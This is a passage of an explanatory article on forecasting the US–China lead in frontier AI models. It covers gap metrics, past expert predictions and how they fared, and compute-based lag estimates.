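# Forecasting which country leads in frontier AI, and how forecasts change after surprise releases

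## What a lead in frontier AI is and how it is forecast

A lead in frontier artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap between the best model of one country or company and that of a rival. Since 2017, officials, scholars, investors and professional forecasters have predicted who would hold that lead and for how long. Nearly all of them compare the United States with China because, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, those two countries have the best models, most AI research and most of the computing power for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, finds that every top-scoring model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

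### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out, and the choice of definition affects forecasts. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models). By that definition, a country whose best model is six months behind is still at the frontier.

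California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 instead defines frontier models as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took 4 × 10^24, a twenty-fifth of that threshold. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25, also falls short. A fixed threshold may suit a law, but it would exclude some of the models that upset the forecasts, so a definition by capability works better here. The drawback is that the frontier keeps moving, so a model can drop in rank while its abilities stay the same. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world to ninth between July and September 2026.

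In late 2026 the main American AI developers, with their models in parentheses, are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides Chinese developers into large technology firms, such as Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups. The most often mentioned startups are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (GLM), which also trades as Z.ai. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

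### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API).

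"Open" means less for AI models than for ordinary software. A September 2026 study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the recipe for its training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, either. The file for Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips.

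Publishing weights is also irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take a model down and make copies harder to find, but the developer cannot make users install a fix. An open-weight release therefore sets a minimum level of capability for every company with enough chips to run the model. Once Moonshot had published K3, any such company had a model of K3's level.

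The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between Chinese and American models, although most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and the leading American models are closed. Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max only through an API, while OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 and Meta has published its Llama series. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and Tom's Hardware presented this in a headline as a finding about China and the United States. Epoch AI measures the two gaps separately. Its average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 is four months, while its figure for Chinese and American models is seven.

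### The gap in points and in months

Analysts state the gap between the leader's best model and the follower's best in either score points or months. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a test in January, 110 in July and 120 in December, and the follower reaches 110 in December. The gap in December is 10 points, or 5 months, because the leader reached 110 in July. The figure in months is the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

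The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, here 120. Any figure given in December is a forecast, based on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research. If the follower gains ten points as fast as the leader gained its last ten, it will reach 120 in May. At half that speed, it will get there in October. It will still be behind at that point if the leader has improved in the meantime.

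A gap in points does not convert to months at a fixed rate. The leader in the example took six months to gain its first ten points and five to gain the next ten, so the same 10-point gap represents less time when the leader is moving faster. The gap in months also grows when neither side releases anything. If both wait until March, the gap in points stays at 10 while the backward-looking gap grows from five months to eight. An estimate made the day after a follower's launch is therefore about as small as it will get until the follower's next launch. Real scores also seldom match exactly. If the follower had scored 105 in December, its level would fall between the leader's January and July models, and the gap would be somewhere between 5 and 11 months.

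Scaling01 calculated the gap both ways for Kimi K3 in July 2026, using Epoch AI's scale. Looking back, the gap was about four and a half to five and a half months. Looking forward, Chinese trend lines were projected to reach the level of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, eleven months after its April 2026 announcement. Quoted gaps of five and eleven months may therefore be based on the same scores.

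A gap in points needs a named scale and a date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that in late November 2026 the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The company had changed the make-up of the index only weeks before, so comparing these scores with those from the previous summer would mix the models' progress with the change in the test.

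### Released models, unreleased models, chips and adoption

Public rankings cover only the models that companies have chosen to show. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to its system card (the document on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model), but the company did not announce it until 7 April. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability. The United States reached that level in February, April or June, depending on the date an analyst picks, and the estimated gap between countries changes by up to three and a half months. Scaling01 cautions that the version in use in February may not have been the one that Anthropic later described.

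ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that release dates understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their strongest models for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It adds two months to the usual seven, a personal estimate that is hard to check from outside. Restricted access also makes it less clear whether a model counts as released. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas organisations must apply for Mythos.

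A lead in chips is a lead in the resources for making models. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute (computing power for training and running models) as Chinese ones, according to an estimate from the think tank IFP that ChinaTalk cites. US export controls target compute by restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. Yet the sixteenfold lead in compute has coexisted with a lead of six or seven months in models, and inferring one from the other requires a theory of how chips turn into capability.

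China ranks first or second in AI adoption depending on whether one counts derivative models, traffic, users or revenue. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that developers have made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face, the largest such family there. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month.

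Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, blames much of the belief that China is winning on people citing strength in inputs (talent, electricity and data) or outcomes (commercial use and diffusion) as evidence about the frontier. Qian thinks most of these matter little to the frontier because advanced chips are the tighter limit. The argument is persuasive for the next year or two, the period Qian has in mind. Over ten years, a country might use abundant electricity and engineers to produce its own chips, so a long-range forecaster would have to reconsider how much they matter.

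So a forecaster has to say which lead they mean, and even careful wording can leave room for dispute. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts, among other things, that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, such as Artificial Analysis or LMArena. (LMArena, now Arena, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.) The prediction is about released models, and anyone can check it. But in July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked first on a web design leaderboard and third on the Artificial Analysis index, so whether the prediction came true depends on whether the web design leaderboard counts as "major".

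### Surprise releases and the main dates

A release is a surprise when the model scores well above what most published forecasts had implied for its maker. A model can be a surprise without taking first place, as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 were, and a new American model that does take first place may simply match the forecasts. A fall in share prices is not proof of a surprise release, since investors can be startled by something that specialists had expected.

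These are the releases that matter most for the forecasts:

- November 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot, to the public.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a closed model.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.
- July 2025: Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, open-weight. Updated versions followed into the spring of 2026.
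- April 2026: DeepSeek previewed V4, open-weight.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot announced Kimi K3, open-weight, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company said that it probably marked the start of artificial general intelligence, as Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported.
- 13 October 2026: Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available. It had announced the model on 30 September for selected cybersecurity partners, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026).
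- 9 November 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- 17 November 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

All the American releases of autumn 2026 in this list are closed.

### The evidence forecasters use

Expert judgement is the oldest kind of evidence and the easiest to produce. Shen (2026) reports in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* that the founder of Zhipu told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would match Anthropic's Fable 5 by the end of the year, and that the two disagreed about the timing. Both men run companies with a stake in the answer. The forecast was also about one fixed model, and Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2 by November, so China could match Fable 5 on time and still be behind.

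Other forecasters count resources such as chips, money, researchers and electricity. IFP, for example, estimates an American lead of about 13 months, based on the sixteenfold difference in compute and how capability has grown with compute in the past. Test scores show a lead about half as long. IFP attributes the discrepancy to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This discrepancy makes a resource count hard to use as a forecast on its own.

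Test scores are the closest thing to a direct measure of the lead, and most of the debate since 2023 has relied on them. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) all publish comparisons, but their results differ, largely because they choose and weight tests differently. State of AI cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for the view that the gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed, whereas Epoch's scale still showed a gap of months. Both describe the present, so a forecast has to extrapolate from them.

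On forecasting platforms and prediction markets, people give probabilities for questions that have a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Their forecasts can then be graded, often by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Questions precise enough to grade this way tend to be narrow, such as which company will top a given leaderboard at the end of a given month.

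Finally, case histories describe what happened after earlier surprises, or how the lead passed from one company to another. There are few of them, and it takes time to learn what kind of event each one was. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, for example, scaling01 could not tell whether it was a break in the Chinese trend or an outlier, and thought only later Chinese releases would show which it was.

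## What experts predicted before 2025 and why

Expert opinion on China's prospects in AI changed direction twice between 2017 and 2024. In 2019, the conventional wisdom was that China was close to becoming the world leader, according to *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019). After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the usual view was that China had fallen far behind. By the last weeks of 2024, some of the people who had said so were taking it back.

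### The 2017 plan and the forecasts of a Chinese lead

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) is a full English translation. The plan has three dated goals:

- By 2020, China's AI technology and applications would be in step with the most advanced in the world, and its core AI industry would be worth over 150 billion yuan.
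- By 2025, some Chinese technologies and applications would lead the world, and the core industry would be worth over 400 billion yuan.
- By 2030, China would be the world's primary AI innovation centre, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan.

These are targets, which a government can set without expecting to meet them. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Some Americans read the goals as more ambitious than they were. CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a think-tank commentary, described the plan as announcing that China would lead the world in AI by 2025, but the State Council had set that goal only for some technologies.

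Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, made a bolder forecast the same year. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding quote him as saying that the Chinese would catch up by 2020 and be better than the Americans by 2025.

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist and former president of Google China, argued in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China would overtake the United States as global leader in AI within a decade, according to Chandler (2018) in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reports that Lee, presenting the book in New York, said China's business AI could pass America's in as few as two years.

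Lee's argument depended on AI having moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation, as he put it in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*. Many practitioners already knew the algorithms, so he expected speed, execution, capital and data to decide the outcome, and he thought China had an edge in each. He conceded that Google probably had more users than Tencent, but Tencent knew much more about each user because its WeChat app combined messaging, payments, shopping and transport. In November 2018 he told a conference that the contest was over who could implement faster and better, not who could invent better, according to Fortune's *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018).

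The claim about discovery was the weak part of Lee's forecast, because large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT) needed much more discovery, and American companies did most of it. Lee has since narrowed the forecast. Three years after the book, in an interview that SRS Networks reposted, he called the United States and China equally powerful. He thought the United States was stronger in business software and China in manufacturing and image recognition. VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment* reports a later version, in which he expected China to pull ahead in consumer applications while American companies still had a chance in business software.

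*Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which Schmidt wrote with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison for the Belfer Center in 2020, argued that China was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within the decade. Their evidence covered products, finance, research, competitions, talent and the national environment. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a 2018 facial recognition contest, and Chinese universities graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. None of this evidence measured general-purpose models. Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced chips for ten years, but they gave that little weight because they thought brain power mattered more in AI than computing power.

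The same essay also made a conditional forecast, which has held up better than its main one. Allison and Schmidt wrote that if the 2020s were an era of implementation, China would have the advantage because it had more data and more people to clean it. If the biggest advances came from breakthroughs like deep learning, the United States would have the advantage because it employed half of the leading researchers and could recruit from the whole world. Frontier models have since seen such breakthroughs. Schmidt also seems to have changed his mind about data. In October 2023 he told Harvard students that their problem was talent and algorithms, not data, according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023).

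### The forecasts of a lasting American lead

Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was an early dissenter. In 2019 he told Vanian that people exaggerated China's strength in AI. He argued this more fully in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee, where he distinguished between a country's capacity to innovate and its capacity to spread new technology through the economy, which he called diffusion. Judged by diffusion, he said, China was far from a science and technology superpower. An essay in China Leadership Monitor likewise criticizes Allison and Schmidt by name for concentrating on research and development.

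In June 2023 Ding, Jenny Xiao and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China was "years, not months" behind its competitors in LLMs. Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years.

They reviewed the Chinese models that had impressed Western commentators. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but only because it combined the predictions of several models. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples, and users found that it struggled with basic maths. They compared Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of faster riders, who would slow down if the leaders did. They acknowledged that Chinese AI's prospects might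 still improve.

Their estimate was reasonable when they made it. In March 2023, a reviewer had judged Ernie Bot slightly worse than GPT-3, which was then almost three years old. But Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, so a gap of years cannot have lasted long.

By 2024, Schmidt had come to a similar view. In May he told Bloomberg that the United States was two or three years ahead, "which in my world is an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). He attributed the lead to China's shortage of chips and said China was ready to win if it could get the hardware.

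Schmidt dropped this view within months. At a Harvard forum in November, he said the United States was falling behind China (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). In a Bloomberg interview about his new book, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind, and that two new Chinese models, one of them Alibaba's Qwen, now rivalled the best American ones. In December, before DeepSeek released R1, he said China had caught up in six months despite the export controls, Quartz reported.

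A year later, Schmidt was pessimistic about China again, this time because he doubted that it could pay for its ambitions, according to *Can China fund its AI ambitions?* (Jiang, 2025). His statements are therefore a better record of how opinion changed among American technology leaders than of the gap between the US and China.

Similar forecasts appeared on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the risks of AI. In 2023 a user called Eva_B posted *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) Eva_B argued that China had neither the resources nor the wish to reach AGI by building larger LLMs. It could not buy the best chips after the US export controls of October 2022, and its attempts to build an advanced chip industry had been failing since the 1990s. Because nobody can fully control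 what an LLM writes, a powerful Chinese model would also eventually break the censorship rules. Eva_B therefore expected that either Chinese models would stay weak, or a company would release a strong one and the government would shut it down.

Several readers disagreed at the time. One argued that China was interested in LLMs, citing its extensive research on them and the 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers it had built. The same reader compared the article's claim to the belief that Russia did not plan to invade Ukraine, since both required trusting a government's words over its actions.

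In *China-AI forecasts*, NathanBarnard (2024) argued that China was unlikely to become rich, or to mount a "meaningful challenge" to American AI companies, without legal reforms that Barnard did not expect in Xi Jinping's lifetime. Barnard based this on economic history, noting that of 53 rich countries and territories that are neither oil states nor microstates, all have the rule of law and all but Singapore and Hong Kong are democracies.

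Commenters on *China-AI forecasts* raised two objections that look good in hindsight. One wrote that national income was the wrong measure because Chinese technology comes from eight coastal provinces and municipalities with 480 million people and about $18,000 of output per head. Another predicted that China would have AGI within about a year of an American laboratory, because the ideas would leak and China could pool its chips for one large training run even if it had only a tenth as many as the United States.

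In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and one of its members said that China was racing towards AGI. A journalist who posts on LessWrong as garrison read the commission's 793-page report and found no evidence for that claim. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern commented on the resulting article, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Citing a podcast by Steve Hsu, a China watcher just back from Beijing and Shanghai, Gwern wrote that China was content to be a fast follower and that nobody there would spend a billion dollars on one training run without approval from the top. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an edited version of the comment, has the United States reaching AGI a year before China, or at most two.

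Gwern took Hsu's phrase "quiet confidence" as a sign of apathy. A reader of *Gwern on creating your own AI race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked Hsu's transcript and found that the phrase described confidence that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. Hsu had also described national plans for data centres and chips.

Nearly all these writers wanted their forecasts to change behaviour. Allison and Schmidt wanted a national effort to beat China. Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted Congress to regulate AI without fear of losing the lead, and *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter on the same forums, made the same case. Eva_B told AI companies that their reason for rushing was unfounded. These aims help explain why so few of the forecasts came with a date or a probability, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

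### How the reasons for an American lead held up

Toner, Xiao and Ding, Schmidt and Eva_B all expected China to lag partly because it was short of advanced chips. The shortage was real and continues. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put American computing power at ten times China's, and IFP's more recent estimate is higher. *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* (Gordon, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Inferring a gap of years from the shortage was a mistake, because DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 a few months after o1 came out. Eva_B had noted in a footnote that Nvidia could still sell China a slower chip, the H800, so the controls were not yet having much effect.

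Toner, Xiao and Ding also argued that Chinese laboratories relied on reproducing and adjusting American research. Among open models, this dependence had partly reversed by March 2025. Gordon reports that the ten best-performing LLMs on Hugging Face were all trained on Alibaba's models that month. But the dependence continued through distillation. Relying on the leader's work is a good reason to expect a follower to stay second, but not to expect it to be far behind, because copying is usually quicker than inventing. The cyclist comparison has not been tested, since American progress has not slowed.

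Of the reasons experts gave, censorship had the least effect. They were right that China censored its chatbots, and Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) notes that these still avoided questions about politics at the end of 2024. But the crackdown Eva_B predicted never came. A month after R1 appeared, Liang attended a meeting with Xi, and Chinese telecom companies then began promoting DeepSeek's models. Toner, Xiao and Ding made the milder claim that censorship would force companies to make their models less useful. Censorship may have held DeepSeek back somewhat, but not enough to keep R1 from matching o1.

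Many people on both sides thought that China did little original research, and the State Council had said so itself in 2017. Early paper counts suggested otherwise. Allison and Schmidt cited a forecast that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited tenth of AI papers in 2020, and *China overtakes US in AI research* (Oikawa and Shimono, 2021) reported that China passed the United States in total AI citations in 2020. Gordon calls R1 remarkably innovative. Garrison replied on LessWrong that R1 had not advanced the absolute frontier, though it may have lowered the cost of reaching it. The evidence since 2023 suggests that pessimists about China were right that American laboratories would reach each new level first, but underestimated how much original engineering a close follower can do.

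The last common reason was that the Chinese state puts stability and control above AGI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, told Newsio that even if the United States did not exist, Beijing would have an incentive not to build an AI it could not control. Analysts still disagree about China's priorities. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* concludes that Chinese policymakers care far more about adopting AI quickly than about AGI. CSET agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, which counts against Ding's diffusion argument, but finds that it has not stopped pursuing AGI. Whichever is right, the reason failed as a forecast of Chinese models. DeepSeek was an offshoot of a hedge fund and had no venture capital, so Beijing's priorities did not determine what it built.

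Toner, Xiao and Ding mentioned weak funding in passing, and that point is harder to judge. Gordon explains that venture capital in China had almost disappeared by 2025, and Schmidt now considers money China's main weakness. Analysts quoted by Jiang expect the government and large technology companies to make up the shortfall.

### "China will not lead" and "China is years behind"

Before 2025, people often made these two claims together, but later evidence has not supported them equally. The table lists the main forecasts and how well each has held up as of December 2026.

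| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017: China level by 2020, ahead by 2025 | 2020 and 2025 | Wrong for frontier models on both dates |
| Lee, 2018: China leads in AI within a decade | 2028 | Open, with China behind on frontier models |
| Allison and Schmidt, 2020: China overtakes in applying AI | 2030 | Open, with China ahead on some measures of use |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023: China years behind and not about to surge ahead | None | Right about who leads, wrong about the distance by January 2025 |
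| Eva_B, 2023: weak Chinese models or a crackdown | None | Wrong |
| NathanBarnard, 2024: no meaningful challenge without legal reform | None | R1 came eleven months later without reform; the verdict depends on "meaningful" |
| Gwern, 2024: China one or two years behind on AGI | None | Open, with a shorter gap in released models |

The claim that China will not lead has been right so far on most broad measures, including Epoch AI's scale and the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 ranked first in web design, but that is a narrower measure. The claim that China is years behind was wrong by early 2025 at the latest.

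Ding admitted to Gordon that spring that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," referring to China's ability to produce breakthroughs of this kind. He did not say that China had taken the lead. In his account, the gap began to close visibly in the autumn of 2024, when Chinese companies were learning to train smaller open models more efficiently. Schmidt changed his mind that same autumn. Gordon writes in the same article that few long-term observers of China's economy were surprised, but Ding was, although he had been writing about Chinese AI for years.

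### The LessWrong dispute

In 2025 a newcomer to LessWrong posted *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, which accused the forum's members of confidently underestimating China and then failing to admit it. Its appendix cited *China-AI forecasts* and named Eva_B, garrison, Eliezer Yudkowsky (the forum's founder) and the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. Leahy had said on a podcast that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries.

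Many replies, collected in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, objected that the quotations concerned what China wanted, not what it could do. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's quotation was about the Communist Party preferring narrow AI it could control, and asked whether that was false. Garrison restored the sentences around the quoted passage, which included an explicit statement that China might be rushing to build AGI after all. Leahy answered that only American companies had been racing when he spoke, and compared the complaint to blaming someone in 2008 for saying in 2006 that there was no recession.

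This defence works for garrison and Yudkowsky, but not for Eva_B, who wrote that China lacked the resources as well as the interest, or for Barnard, whose whole argument was about ability. Leahy's remark had no time limit, so it is hard to say what would have refuted it. Garrison conceded that Gwern's comment about China's lack of interest and investment had not aged well, and named evidence that would show a state race to AGI, such as the government gathering much of the country's computing power into one project. The accuser rejected that test without offering another and insisted that China had "obviously caught up", though by Epoch AI's measure it had not.

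A collection like this can show that a particular person made a particular forecast and, if it includes the full text and date, whether the forecast failed. It cannot show how often a community was wrong or in which direction it leaned, because the collector chose the quotations for having underestimated China. Anyone could have made the opposite list in 2021 from Schmidt's 2017 forecast and the bolder passages of Lee's book. The collector also included a short list of good predictions, but picked those by hand too.

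Grading everything that people wrote in one place over a fixed period would be fairer. The discussions under Eva_B's and Barnard's articles are a small sample, and readers in both argued at the time that China would follow closely. Even a complete count would miss some of the better forecasts. One LessWrong user recalled expecting, before DeepSeek was well known, that some unknown Chinese laboratory would do something great, without knowing which one or when. The user had thought the idea too vague to write down.

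## What counts of chips, money and researchers predicted

Many of the experts who expected China to stay behind pointed to its shortage of chips, but few worked out how long a delay the shortage implied. Forecasters can estimate that delay by counting each country's resources. This approach assumes that AI capability comes from inputs a country can accumulate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three: compute, better algorithms and data. A company with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments in search of better algorithms. On this reasoning, the country with more resources should lead, and its lead should lengthen as its advantage in resources grows.

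The United States has more resources than China and leads it in AI, but the length of the lead fits the argument from resources less well. American private investment in AI was nearly 12 times China's in 2024, according to Stanford figures that Li and Yin cite in *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025). The ratio almost doubled in 2025, to 23 times ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). Yet Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, from about the start of December 2026, still put Chinese developers only around six months behind.

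### Money, chips and people

Private investment is the money that outside investors put into AI companies, so it leaves out what large firms spend from their own earnings. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave a House committee some figures for this spending in April. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

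The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends on which chips analysts count. They usually convert every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would do the same number of operations per second. The world's AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at 2.8 million, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, gives the United States 75% of frontier compute and China 15%, a ratio of five to one.

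No single laboratory can use a whole country's chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The ratio between countries can therefore differ from IFP's figure of sixteen, which is a ratio between laboratories.

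The ratio is even larger for newly made chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, which makes the American figure 43 to 111 times as large. That ratio would be right for a forecast only if Chinese laboratories had only Huawei's chips, but they have had several other sources.

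China looks stronger in researchers than in any other resource, if they are counted by origin. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Many of them work in America. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, so its small staff did not stop it from following closely.

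### Composite national indices

Some researchers combine counts like these into one score per country. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, compared 36 countries on 42 indicators. It came out in November 2024, about two months before DeepSeek R1. The United States scored 70.06 points for 2023, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21.

The team rescaled each indicator so that the highest country got 100 and the lowest got 0. They then averaged the indicators into eight groups, such as research, economy and infrastructure, and averaged the groups into one score. Four senior members of the team each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the median became the default. Visitors to the website can change the weights.

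In late 2024, the 30-point difference was a poor guide to whether a Chinese model would soon rival the best American ones. Few of the 42 indicators concern the most capable models, and those few count how many models a country produced, not how good they were. Other indicators include internet speed, mentions of AI in legislatures, the tone of social media posts and the number of AI degree courses taught in English. Five rely on LinkedIn, which has few users in China. Where a country had no figure, the team used the median of all the countries.

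Li and Yin built a rival index in which the United States scored 68.1 and China 59.4. They used seven groups of indicators and rescaled them between fixed benchmarks, so one country's extreme value did not set the scale for the rest. China scored higher than the United States on "social impact", which covers indicators such as mobile payments and industrial robots. The gap between the two countries is 9 points in Li and Yin's index and 30 in the other, mostly because the indices include different indicators and scale them differently. Neither team offered a way to convert points into months.

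### The lag that a compute disadvantage implies

Forecasters can convert a ratio of compute into months of lead if they know how fast AI is progressing. Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. A new method that reaches the same ability with a third of the compute triples a developer's effective compute.

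Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows g-fold every year and that the follower always has 1/k as much. Call the leader's present level 1. The follower has 1/k today and will have g^t / k after t years, so it reaches the leader's present level when g^t / k = 1. Solving for t gives

lag = ln k / ln g years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With k = 5 and g = 15, the lag is 1.61 / 2.71 = 0.59 years, or about 7 months. With k = 10 and g = 5, it is 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

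The lag depends on the logarithm of k, so large changes in resources change it only slightly. At g = 15, doubling the follower's disadvantage adds three months, whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. This may be why the investment ratio could almost double without an obvious effect on the models. Faster progress shortens the lag, because the leader's advantage is a fixed multiple and the follower grows by that multiple sooner when the whole field is moving quickly.

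Estimates of g combine growth in hardware with growth in efficiency. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Efficiency is much less certain:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools several estimates. One, from 231 language models, is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain a year. Another, from the falling price of running open-weight models, is 3.2-fold a year.
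- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes him.
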